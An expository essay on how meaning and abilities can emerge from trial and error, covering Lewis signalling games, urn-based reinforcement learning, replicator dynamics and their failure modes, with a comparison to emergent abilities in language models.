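# Emergence of meaning and ability from trial and error in learned systems

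## What is being claimed when meaning or ability is said to emerge?

In its broadest sense, emergence is the appearance of organised structure or ability that no designer specified in advance. Researchers who study signalling games, communication between artificial neural networks and the abilities of language models often explain it as the result of trial and error, in which the system varies its behaviour, successful behaviour persists, the rest drops out, and a working code or skill builds up over many rounds.

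The smallest example uses a set-up with two agents that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In each round, a coin flip puts the world in one of two states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both agents get a reward when the receiver performs it. At the start, the signals mean nothing and both agents choose at random. After a success, each agent becomes a little more likely to repeat its choice in the same situation. After a failure, nothing changes. In *Signals*, a book on such games, Skyrms (2008) cites a proof that the pair will, with probability one, arrive at a code under which the act always fits the state. Chance early successes determine which signal goes with which state.

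The other example is addition in language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, or parameters, that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training scores the model only on this prediction, not on addition, yet some models can add. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results from an earlier survey for a benchmark of three-digit sums, on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Newer models have long since surpassed these results, but the example is still a clear one.

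People who say that the code or the addition "emerged" are usually making three claims. The origin claim is that no designer specified the structure. The sufficiency claim is that trying variations and keeping those that succeed is enough to produce it, without foresight or a prior language. The generality claim is that the same explanation applies to signalling games, networks that have to communicate and language models.

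Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Someone might accept the origin and sufficiency claims for the two agents and still deny that we can learn anything about a language model from their case. The two agents learn by trial and error in the strict sense: their behaviour varies randomly, and what succeeds is reinforced. Game theorists also study a wider class, adaptive dynamics, which includes any process that makes better-performing behaviours more frequent, whether through learning, imitation or reproduction. Whether language model training belongs to either class depends on how it works.

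### Objectives, optimisation and gradient descent

An objective is the quantity that designers set training up to improve. It is the payoff for the two agents, and prediction error for a language model in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from existing text. Optimisation is any process that tends to raise or lower a stated quantity, whether or not it reaches the best value. Any method that does this counts, including guessing at random and keeping the best guess so far.

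How well a method works depends on how success varies across the possible answers. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995) gives some everyday examples. A thief with a stolen bank card faces 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A wrong guess doesn't help him choose the next one, so he can only try them one by one. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertiliser can use hill-climbing, adding more for as long as the yield rises and stopping when it begins to fall. Hill-climbing fails with a drug that lowers blood pressure somewhat at a low dose, very little at a medium dose and most at a high dose, because a doctor who starts low and raises the dose in this way will stop at the smaller of the two peaks of effectiveness.

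A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by weights, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. They start out random, and training has to find a setting of them, among billions, that makes the error small. Gradient descent does this by calculating, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

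new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and its error is (*w* − 3)². The slope at 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08. The steps shrink as the weight approaches 3, where the slope is zero. In a real network, backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the layers.

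A language model's error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. When a text contains "412 + 365 =", the continuation is nearly always 777, so a network that can add will on average have a lower error on such lines than one that cannot. The error can therefore favour networks that can add, even though it measures only how well they predict the next token.

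The two agents act first, and the outcome then strengthens the act or leaves it alone, whereas in gradient descent a calculation picks the direction before the weights move. Cziko therefore classes backpropagation as "instructionist", meaning that the environment shapes the system directly instead of selecting among variants. He compares it to a locksmith pressing a blank key into a lock and filing it along the marks. He adds that when a network gets stuck at a poor local optimum, someone must restart it from new random weights or change its structure, which brings back blind variation. He was writing about the networks of the 1990s, but his contrast between instruction and selection is still the main difficulty for the generality claim.

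### Where a specification can hide

The origin claim is harder to check than it looks, because a designer can build structure into a system through its design, objective or data.

In Skyrms's first learning model, reinforcement worked on complete strategies, such as "send signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2", and he left out strategies that ignore the state or the signal. He concedes that "the modeler has done some of the work for the learners". He then applied reinforcement to single choices, in the two-agent version described above, and the code still appeared. Even in that version, he supplied exactly as many signals and acts as there were states.

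The objective in this game is even stricter. It fixes one right act for each state and rewards both agents equally, so neither can gain by misleading the other. The sender has four possible fixed rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into acts. Of the sixteen possible pairs of rules, two succeed every time. The designer has defined success, and the agents have to find one of those two pairs. Finding one is a real result because neither agent knows the other's rule, but it is much less than inventing meaning from nothing.

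The data contribute almost nothing to the agents' code, since a fair coin carries no information about which signal should go with which state. Language models are close to the reverse. Their objective does not mention addition, but their training text contains sums with correct answers and explanations of how to carry a digit. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure comes from simple parts that follow simple rules, as in physics and chemistry. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts structure from an environment that is already complex. They put language models firmly in this second group, with organisms, brains and economies.

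The sums in a language model's training text don't show that someone specified its ability to add. The people who wrote them were doing accounts or teaching children, and the engineers who collected the text did not choose it line by line. Still, the claim that nobody specified the ability is much safer about the model's objective than about its data. The reverse is true of the signalling game, which is an early difficulty for the claim that one account covers both systems.

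### Four uses of "emergent"

People who disagree about emergence are often using the word differently. Krakauer and colleagues review how it is used in writing on language models and compare this with its older use in the science of complex systems. Their review yields four senses of the word.

In one sense, an ability is emergent if it is *unspecified*, meaning that nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Papers that report analogical reasoning or internal "world models" in language models tend to use "emergent" in this sense, and the origin claim depends on the same sense.

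An ability may also count as emergent because it is *sudden*, staying near zero as models grow and then jumping, as the addition scores did between 13 and 175 billion parameters, or because it is *unpredictable* from smaller models. The best-known definition, which Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, combines the two: emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and "thus" could not have been predicted by extrapolation. That inference is doubtful, because a sudden change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature, and a slow improvement can still be a surprise. Suddenness also depends on the measure. A follow-up study found that some of the jumps smoothed out under scores that gave credit for partial success, though other researchers question how widely that holds.

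The fourth sense comes from physics. A property is emergent if it lets us *describe the system by a few higher-level variables* that still predict what it will do, which is called coarse-graining. The usual example is a fluid, whose flow an engineer can predict from pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for this sense, and for language models they ask for evidence of new coarse-grained representations inside the network in addition to good performance. They argue that very few of the so-called emergent features of language models meet this standard, and that "learning" or "compression" would describe most of them well enough.

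Something can be emergent in one sense but not in another. A pocket calculator has a compact higher-level description (it adds), yet nobody calls its arithmetic emergent, because engineers put it there. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, though no design or selection aimed at that. In the two agents' code, nobody specified which signal goes with which state. The code builds up by small reinforcements, so it need not appear suddenly. An observer can predict that some code will appear but not which one. Once it has appeared, the observer can use the rule "signal 1 goes with state 1" to predict the receiver's acts without any record of past payoffs, so the code also passes a modest version of the physicists' test.

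### An old idea

Skyrms traces the idea to Democritus, the Greek atomist, who held that names are conventional and arose by chance. The rival ancient view was that some signals have their meaning by nature. Skyrms replies that an innate code needs explaining as much as an invented one, because after Darwin we have to ask how it evolved.

Democritus offered no detailed mechanism, but the psychologist Edward Thorndike supplied one for animals. His law of effect, stated in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), is that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to preserve. Timing also matters. He wrote that a cat whose box opens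 one second after it turns a button will soon form the habit, but that if the door took 500 seconds to open, the cat would almost certainly never learn.

Thorndike applied the law to speech. An infant babbles, adults reward the sounds they can interpret as words, and the child learns to use those sounds to get results. This resembles the game with two agents, except that the adults already know the code. Thorndike also denied that an infant's early movements are random, because inherited nature fixes the response to each situation. On his account, trial and error selects from inherited responses, which are part of the system's design even though no person designed them.

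Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, gave the general pattern its usual name, "blind variation and selective retention", in a 1960 article on creative thought. "Blind" means that the variants arise without foresight of which will work, though some may be more likely to arise than others. By 1974 Campbell was calling the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements" (quoted in Cziko), which is about the strongest form of the generality claim. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003), which Mark Bickhard completed after Campbell's death, gives the argument for it. They reason that if a process regularly meets some standard, then either it does so by luck, or something guided it, or selection weeded out the failures. Luck does not explain a regularity, and guidance must itself have come from luck or from earlier selection, so only selection is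 left as an explanation.

The argument proves less than the generality claim needs. It allows that guidance can fully account for the immediate result as long as there is selection somewhere behind it, so it cannot settle whether training a neural network is itself a case of variation and selection. The account is also so broad that Bickhard and Campbell count the growth of a crystal as an instance, because molecules move blindly in a solution and those that land in the right position stick. An account that fits crystals and languages equally well does little to explain what is particular to languages. Heintz thinks Campbell's project is still worth pursuing, but criticises it for assuming blind variation and selective retention in the history of science.

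The behaviourist B. F. Skinner drew the boundary more narrowly. In *Selection by Consequences*, Skinner (1981) described selection as a kind of causation that occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", which excludes crystals but allows for computers. He found it in natural selection, individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures. In a later version of the paper, Skinner (1984) wrote that events following an individual's new response can strengthen that response.

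The connection between these levels shows where an animal gets its objective. Callebaut and Riedl (1997), in their preface to a memorial issue of *Evolution and Cognition* for Campbell, quote a reading of his work in which natural selection arranged the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning normally favours useful behaviour. The fit is loose. Thorndike had already noticed that overeating and alcohol satisfy people far beyond the point of usefulness. Engineers choose a language model's objective, and they may also get abilities they did not ask for.

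Two objections apply to every version of the claim. The first is that a structure can work without having meaning, because a signal can reliably guide an action without representing anything, truly or falsely. The second is that "emergence" only renames optimisation and explains nothing further, since someone set up a process to improve a quantity and the process improved it.

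## How can trial and error give a signal its meaning?

David Lewis devised the two-agent game to answer an objection to the idea that language rests on convention. Words seem conventional because English speakers could have swapped "cow" and "wolf" without losing anything. The objection is that the obvious way to set up a convention is to agree on it, and people without a language cannot discuss an agreement. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea in 1921 by imagining "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). W. V. Quine later raised the same difficulty and doubted that talk of convention helps anyone understand language.

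Lewis, in *Convention*, answered that people can have a convention without ever agreeing to it. One of his examples is a telephone call that is cut off after three minutes. Both people want to keep talking, which requires one to ring back while the other waits, so each has to guess what the other will do. Lewis called this a coordination problem and looked for its equilibria, which are combinations of choices where nobody could have done better by acting differently alone. In one equilibrium the original caller rings back and the other person waits, and in the other they swap roles. If original callers usually ring back, everyone has a reason to keep to that pattern, even though no one proposed it. Lewis thought choosing a language was also a coordination problem, because it matters little to a speaker which language she uses as long as her neighbours use it too.

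### The game and its symmetry

The signalling game applies this idea to single signals. Call the signals A and B, number each act after the state it fits, and let a success pay each agent 1. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the average payoff for each pair of fixed rules, with the sender's rules in the rows and the receiver's in the columns:

| | Act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
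|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis used the term "signalling systems" for the two pairs that earn 1. Either agent in such a pair would lose by changing rules alone, which makes the pair a strict Nash equilibrium. "Always A" together with "always act 1" is a weaker equilibrium, because neither agent would gain or lose by changing rules alone, so neither has a reason to keep its rule.

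In one pair that earns 0, the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, but the receiver reads them the other way round. An observer could infer the state from the signal with certainty, yet the receiver gets every act wrong. A reliable connection between signal and state is therefore not enough for communication. Skyrms counts communication as successful when the receiver acts as he would have if he had seen the state himself. This test doesn't refer to thoughts or intentions, so biologists can apply it to bacteria as well as people.

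Exchanging A and B in both rules of any pair in the table leaves the payoff the same. A sender who used A for state 1 now uses B, and the receiver's responses change to match. According to Skyrms, this symmetry makes meaning in the game purely conventional, since nothing about A suits it to state 1 better than B. But the symmetry also creates a difficulty, which Skyrms named the "curse of symmetry". If neither code has an advantage, two agents who cannot talk have no reason to settle on one of them.

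### Rational players and simple learners

Lewis's own solution relied on players who reason. They stay with a code because they have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, which means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They first find a code because one option is salient, meaning that it stands out. For example, someone warning others about quicksand might sink a scarecrow in it up to the chest.

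Huttegger recounts that Skyrms objected to both parts of this solution. Players may already have to communicate to know so much about each other, in which case the account explains one language by assuming another. Sometimes no code is salient, and a basic explanation has to cover that case too. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for people who already see it as standing for a person, possibly themselves. Cubitt and Sugden defended Lewis in 2003. On their reading, the players need only have reason to believe that they share some background information and some ways of drawing conclusions from it. Huttegger replies by asking where those reasons come from. The defence lowers the demands on Lewis's players, but they still start with a good deal of mutual understanding.

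Skyrms's account doesn't require signallers to reason at all. He notes that monkeys, birds, bees and even bacteria have signalling systems, and few people would attribute common knowledge to bacteria. He looks for the simplest processes by which individuals could learn to signal and species could evolve signals. To study learning, he uses agents that do little more than keep a tally of which of their own choices have succeeded. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, point out that such players may not know that they are coordinating with anyone, or even that they are playing a communication game.

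### The urn model

The learning rule comes from the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who proposed it in 1970 as a quantitative form of Thorndike's law of effect. The probability of a choice is proportional to the total reward that it has earned so far. Urns filled with coloured balls can do the bookkeeping. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, analysed a version in which the sender has one urn for each state and the receiver has one urn for each signal. At the start, every urn holds two balls, one for each available choice. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses the same kind of model and still describes equal starting weights of 1 as a common choice. A round goes as follows:

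1. A fair coin picks state 1 or state 2.
2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for that state, sends the signal that its colour stands for and puts the ball back.
3. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal, performs the act that its colour stands for and puts the ball back.
4. If the act fits the state, each agent adds another ball of the colour it drew to the urn it drew from. If the act does not fit, the urns stay as they are.

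In the first round every choice is even, so the agents succeed with probability 1/2. Suppose that they do succeed, in state 1 and with signal A. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The other two urns have not changed. In the next round, the chances of success are these:

| State | Through signal A | Through signal B | Total |
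|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 11/18 |
| 2 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 5/12 |

Each state comes up half the time, so the average chance of success is 37/72, or about 51.4%. This is only a small gain overall, and the agents do worse than before in state 2, because the receiver is now more likely to choose act 1 whenever A arrives. But this bias also helps the code form. In state 2, B now leads to success more often than A does, by three to two, so the next reinforcement in that state will probably go to B. Over both states, 25 of the 37 chances in 72 would strengthen the code "A for state 1, B for state 2" and 12 would strengthen the opposite code, so after one lucky success, the next success is about twice as likely to strengthen the first code as the opposite one.

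The second success can increase this lead or erase it. If it comes in state 2 with signal B, the average chance of success rises to 5/9. If it comes in state 2 with signal A, the receiver becomes equally likely to answer A with either act, and the average chance falls back to 1/2.

Skyrms first applied reinforcement to whole strategies, which also strengthens responses the agents have not yet tried. Suppose each agent chooses only between the two rules that make use of what it sees, with one ball for each rule. After a first success in state 1 with signal A, the sender adds a ball for the rule "A in state 1, B in state 2". This also makes B more likely in state 2, which has not yet come up. The receiver's new ball likewise affects its response to B, which it has not yet seen. The chance of success rises to 5/9 in both states, while learners that reinforce single acts average 37/72. Skyrms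 thought that reinforcing strategies went against the spirit of Democritus, because learners should not have to conceive of their problem as a choice among strategies. When he reinforced single acts instead, there were four interacting learning processes, one for each urn, rather than two. The agents could also now drift into ignoring the state or the signal.

### Why a code forms with probability one

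Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and *c* and *d* the numbers of A and B balls in the urn for state 2. The two agents always add balls in the same rounds, so these four numbers also give the contents of the receiver's urns. From a formula that Argiento and colleagues derive, the average chance of success is

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)]

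After the first success in the example, *a* is 2 and the others are 1, so the fraction is 1/72. Since a square cannot be negative, the average chance never falls below 1/2. The sign of *ad* − *bc* shows which code is ahead. It is positive when the sender is more likely to send A in state 1 than in state 2, and negative when the sender is more likely to send A in state 2. When the difference is zero, the receiver can learn nothing about the state from the signal.

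Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the proportion of successful rounds tends to 1 and the balls in each urn become almost all one colour. Each of the two codes forms with probability 1/2. The theorem assumes two states, two signals and two acts, with the state chosen by independent flips of a fair coin and each urn starting with one ball of each colour. The agents would still reach a code from any other positive starting numbers, but the two codes might not be equally likely.

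The main danger is that the agents might get stuck where *ad* − *bc* is zero. There, further successes strengthen all the choices in proportion on average, so they don't favour either code. But the draws are random, so they move the difference off zero, and later rounds then push it farther in the same direction on average. Argiento and colleagues use this to show that the probability of settling on useless signals is zero. The hardest part of the proof deals with cases where one state or signal has almost dropped out, because the random fluctuations become too small there for the standard argument.

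"With probability one" describes unlimited play, and the theorem doesn't give a speed of learning. Even after a lucky run of ten successes in state 1 with A, ten in state 2 with B and no other successes, the chance of success is only about 85%. After a hundred of each, it is about 98%. Balls for the wrong choices never leave the urns, so failures become rarer but never impossible. Learning also slows down as the urns fill, so early luck matters much more than late luck. Adding a ball to an urn with one ball of each colour raises the chance of drawing the added colour from 50% to about 67%, but in an urn with fifty of each, it raises that chance only to about 50.5%.

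### From a pair of learners to a population

A population can arrive at a code even if none of its members learns by trial and error. Suppose that each individual follows a fixed rule and that imitation or reproduction spreads the more successful rules. The standard model of such adaptive dynamics is the replicator equation, which Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, call the fundamental dynamical model of evolutionary game theory:

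rate of change of *p* = *p* × (*u* − *ū*)

Here *p* is the share of the population that uses a strategy, *u* is the strategy's average payoff and *ū* is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. The equation covers only selection, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Every strategy therefore has to be present from the start.

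Skyrms's simplest case has one population of senders and another of receivers, and all of them use rules that respond to what they see. Let *s* be the share of senders who use A for state 1 and B for state 2, and let *r* be the share of receivers who read the signals in that way. A sender of this kind succeeds whenever she meets a receiver of the matching kind, so her average payoff is *r*, and the other senders earn 1 − *r*. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation gives

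rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*)(2*r* − 1)

rate of change of *r* = *r*(1 − *r*)(2*s* − 1)

If both shares are exactly one half, neither changes. But suppose 60% of receivers read A as state 1 while the senders are evenly divided. The senders who use A for state 1 earn 0.6 and the others earn 0.4, so *s* rises above one half. The receivers who read A as state 1 then earn more than the others, and the two shares reinforce each other until everyone uses the same code.

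An early majority among senders or receivers alone does not guarantee which code the population will adopt. If 60% of receivers read A as state 1 but only 30% of senders use it that way, the receivers shift towards the senders faster than the senders shift towards them, and the population settles on the opposite code. In the equations, the population goes to one code when *s* + *r* is greater than 1 and to the other when it is less than 1. A population that starts with a sum of exactly 1 never reaches a code if left undisturbed, but the slightest disturbance moves the sum away from 1.

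Physicists call this kind of process symmetry breaking because the rules treat the two codes alike but the outcome favors one. The urns start in balance, and random draws upset it. The replicator equation has no randomness, so the code that forms depends on the starting shares. In both models, the dynamics explain why some code forms, but only chance or history explains why it is one code rather than the other. Skyrms regards this as the answer to the worry that there is no sufficient reason for one code to evolve instead of the other. Huttegger and colleagues explain that the two models are also mathematically related, because the learning process approximates a variant of the replicator equation as the urns fill up and each new ball matters less.

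Skyrms's two-population example leaves out individuals who ignore the state or the signal, much as his first learning model did. Huttegger included them in a version where each individual sometimes sends and sometimes receives. This makes sixteen types, including some whose sending and receiving rules do not match. He proved that if the states are equally likely, almost every starting mixture still ends in one of the two codes. Each code is also evolutionarily stable, which means that when nearly everyone uses it, selection removes a small group that does anything else.

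### What the modeller supplies

In addition to the matching numbers of signals and acts and the shared reward, the modeller has fixed several less obvious things by the time the first ball leaves an urn:

- **States:** the sender never confuses them.
- **Signals:** they cost nothing to send and always arrive intact.
- **Roles:** one agent always sends and the other always receives.
- **Chances:** each state comes up half the time, whatever happened before.
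- **Learning rule:** each agent keeps a separate record for each situation, credits every reward to the choice it has just made and never forgets.

The process still has to settle whether the signals will give the receiver any information about the state, and which signal will go with which state. Chance settles the pairing, since both options work equally well. Making the signals informative is the real achievement, because agents who draw at random from fresh urns succeed no more often than a receiver who guesses.

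The model does not explain where the states come from. The sender has an urn for each state before any signal has a use, so she can already tell apart everything the signals will come to distinguish. Skyrms allows that a "state" could be what the sender wants to communicate, and the "act" the receiver's conclusion that she wanted to communicate it. If so, the thoughts come first and trial and error only attaches signals to them. For bacteria, a state might be just a chemical condition that the cell detects. In both cases, the model explains how signals become attached to distinctions the agents can already draw. This answers Russell's point about the speechless elders, because the agents reach a convention without discussing it, but it does not explain how thought gets its content.

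Experiments with people give similar results. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) had small groups play Lewis's game, and the groups quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant. This is good evidence that explicit agreement is unnecessary, but weaker evidence for Skyrms's simple learners, because human players already have a language and can reason about what their partners are likely to do. The case for very simple learners depends mainly on the mathematics, and therefore on the listed assumptions. These include the fair coin, and when Argiento and colleagues simulated the same game with unequal chances, some of the receivers learned to ignore the signal.

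## When does trial and error fail to produce a working code?

In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals*, Skyrms recalls claiming in 1996 that the emergence of meaning is "a moral certainty", so probable that nobody could tell the difference from certainty. The urn theorem supports this claim for two equally likely states. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, report that perfect codes do not always form in larger games, or in games where some states are more common than others, although some researchers had expected them to.

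### When one state is much more common

Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who always performs act 1 is then right 90% of the time, whatever the sender does. Act 2 is the better response to signal B only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to send B in state 2 as in state 1. A sender who has only begun to favour B in state 2 is far below that ratio, so the receiver does better by ignoring her. Once he ignores her, all her signals succeed equally often, so she has no reason to use them more clearly. In the urn model, failures also carry no penalty, so, as Barrett and Zollman point out, nothing undoes the habit of using several signals for the common state.

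Huttegger proved a similar result for populations that follow the replicator equation. If two states are not equally likely, a sizeable set of starting mixtures leads to receivers who always choose the act for the more common state. His simulations suggest that when one state is almost certain, such mixtures are nearly as common as those that lead to a code.

The receivers in this example miss the payoff in only one round in ten. But the model gives every success the same payoff, and in nature the rare state might be the arrival of a predator. If success in the rare state were worth nine times as much, always performing act 1 would yield no more than always performing act 2, and the population would be back in the balanced case. So a rare state is an obstacle only if it adds little to the total payoff.

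### Stuck at two-thirds

With three or more states, the agents can get stuck even if all the states are equally likely. Barrett and Zollman give an example with three states and three signals:

| State | Signal sent | Act that follows | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 3 | B or C, equally often | 3 | 1 |

The agents succeed in two-thirds of rounds, although they have enough signals to succeed every time. They could fix this by using C for state 2, but neither can do so alone. If the sender sends C in state 2, the receiver responds with act 3 and the round fails. If the receiver answers C with act 2, the round also fails, because the sender uses C only in state 3. A sender who switched all at once to A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3 would lower the success rate to one-half. The receiver can't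 raise the success rate by changing his response to A either, because any gain in state 1 would be offset by an equal loss in state 2.

Hu and colleagues analysed the urn model for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, with one right act for each state. If there are *M* states, the chance of success is

(1/*M*) × the sum, over all pairs of a state and a signal, of (chance that the sender uses the signal in that state) × (chance that the receiver answers it with the right act)

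They proved that, whatever the urns contain, the expected chance of success after the next round is at least as high as the present chance. In the two-state game, for example, the round after a first success has a one-in-six probability of undoing the gain, but on average it raises the chance of success from about 51.4% to about 52.1%. A quantity that never falls on average and has an upper limit converges with probability one, so the chance of success does too, though not necessarily to 1.

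This happens because, on average, a pairing of a state and a signal gains share if its efficiency is above the mean and loses share if it is below. Hu and colleagues define a pairing's efficiency as its share of all the sender's balls, divided by the product of the state's share and the signal's share. In the three-state example, state 3 comes to hold half of the balls, because it succeeds twice as often as each of the other states. Signal A also holds half. The pairing of state 1 with A has a quarter of the balls, so its efficiency is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 × 1/2) = 2. The pairing of state 3 with B also has a quarter, so its efficiency is 1/4 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4) = 2. All four surviving pairings are equally efficient, so reinforcement does not favour any of them.

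### Which codes can last

In this example, B and C are synonyms, which are different signals for the same state. A is an informational bottleneck, a signal that the sender uses for more than one state. Hu and colleagues found that a code can contain both and still last, as long as no single pairing involves both a synonym and a bottleneck.

To see why such a pairing disappears, suppose the sender uses A and B for state 1 and also uses A for state 2. In state 1, B always succeeds because it has no other use, while A sometimes fails because the receiver may take it to mean state 2. The sender therefore moves towards B in state 1, leaving A for state 2. This corrects the code. The three-state example has no such overlap, so the correction cannot start.

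The rule divides a lasting code into separate clusters, each with either one state or one signal. Signalling always succeeds for a state with several signals of its own. If several states share one signal, their chances of success add up to 1, because the receiver can perform only one act at a time. Each cluster therefore contributes as much success as one perfectly signalled state, so the success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. Hu and colleagues give an example with five states, one bottleneck and one pair of synonyms, which makes four clusters and a success rate of 80%.

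The rule also explains why two states and two signals are a special case in which only a perfect code can last. Having fewer than two clusters would put both states and both signals into one, which the rule forbids. With three states and three signals, a lasting code can have a success rate of either 1 or 2/3.

Hu and colleagues proved that every pattern that obeys the rule and leaves no state or signal out has a probability above zero of becoming the final code. They did not prove how large these probabilities are, so we have to rely on simulations for that. Barrett ran each game 1,000 times, with a million rounds per run. Barrett and Zollman report that runs failed to reach a perfect code 9.6% of the time with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. They state that a run counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80%, but the eight-state figure equals the share of runs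 that ended below 87.5%.

Most of the failed runs still produced a useful code. The failures with three states ended near a success rate of 2/3, and those with four near 3/4. With eight states, about 92% of the failures reached a success rate of at least 75%. Barrett and Zollman were puzzled that no run ended below one-half. Hu and colleagues' theorem allows worse outcomes from lopsided codes, which are evidently very rare. For example, seven of the eight states could share one signal while the eighth used the other seven, for a success rate of 1/4.

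The failure rates also depend on the starting weights in the urns. Barrett and Zollman note that the agents are significantly less likely to get stuck when these weights are much smaller than the rewards, rather than equal to them, apparently because the agents explore more quickly at first.

Populations can also get stuck with an imperfect code. Huttegger proved that with three or more states, however likely each one is, some sizeable set of starting mixtures does not lead to a perfect code. He also describes Christina Pawlowitsch's result that the imperfect states in which a population can come to rest still allow partial communication, with some synonyms and some ambiguous signals. According to Hu and colleagues, the imperfect codes that can last among urn learners correspond to the strategies she had identified as neutrally stable, meaning that selection does not favour any rare alternative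 over them.

Even the simplest form of trial and error is enough to produce some communication when the states are equally likely, but it is enough to produce the best code only in special cases.

### When the agents want different things

In all these failures, the sender and receiver share every reward. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, examined what happens as their interests diverge. They used games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, and compared how the sender and receiver rank the acts in each state. Their measure of common interest, *C*, falls as the two agents rank more pairs of acts in opposite orders, from 1 if the rankings agree in every state to 0 if they are exactly reversed in every state.

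*C* can take ten values in these games. For each value, the simulations covered 1,500 games with random payoffs, each run from 1,000 random starting mixtures of senders and receivers under the replicator equation. A run counted as communication if, at its end, the receivers' acts carried more than a thousandth of a bit of information about the state. This is a low threshold, since a perfect code carries about 1.58 bits, so the counts show how often some information gets through rather than how good the codes are.

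The share of runs with communication rose steadily with common interest (*C*), but in 165 of the 1,500 games with *C* = 1, communication never evolved. In those games, the same act was best in every state, so the receivers had no use for information.

When senders and receivers had completely reversed preferences (*C* = 0), a few populations kept exchanging information but never settled on a stable code. Receivers used the signals to choose acts that were good for them and bad for the senders. Senders then did better if they changed which signal went with which state, because the receivers' existing responses now favoured the senders, until the receivers adapted. In one game, the amount of information cycled between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation, all communication at *C* = 0 disappeared, so these cycles look fragile.

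Biologists and economists have long argued that costly signals can keep communication honest when interests conflict. A hungry chick and a well-fed one both want food, but the parent wants to feed only the hungry one. If begging costs enough, it may be worthwhile only for a chick that needs the food. Huttegger and colleagues reviewed what the replicator equation predicts for such games. Honest signalling is possible when the cost is high enough, but simulations suggest that surprisingly few starting mixtures of strategies lead to it. Many more lead to a mixed outcome in which senders are honest some of the time and receivers respond some of the time. This outcome requires only a low cost, which fits experiments and field studies, where the observed costs are usually too low to enforce full honesty.

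They also describe a small population that communicates without any signalling costs. The receiver wants to match the state, but the sender always prefers the same act, "high". In a large population, the sender's signals carry no information at equilibrium. In the small one, individuals copy successful strategies and very occasionally try a new one at random. When the high state has a 40% probability, the population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly. A sender earns 0.48 on average when nobody communicates and 0.88 when everybody does. If she then starts to deceive the receivers, she earns 1. Moving from silence to honesty raises her payoff more than moving from honesty to deception, so the population makes the first step more readily than the second. The effect weakens as the population grows.

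All these results concern populations. Huttegger and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no results for reinforcement learners with conflicting interests, so the theorems about urns cover only agents who share every reward.

### Ways out of the trap

For agents who do share their interests, several changes to the process make perfect codes more likely.

Barrett and Zollman tested a rule with **punishment**, which adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. In the eight-state game, the share of runs that ended with a success rate of at least 87.5% rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Under the original rule, a choice that always works gains balls twice as fast per use as one that works half the time. Under the new rule, it gains them four times as fast (2 against 0.5), so mediocre habits have less time to become entrenched. The agents now have to react to failure as well as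 success, but they still don't need foresight or any knowledge of each other.

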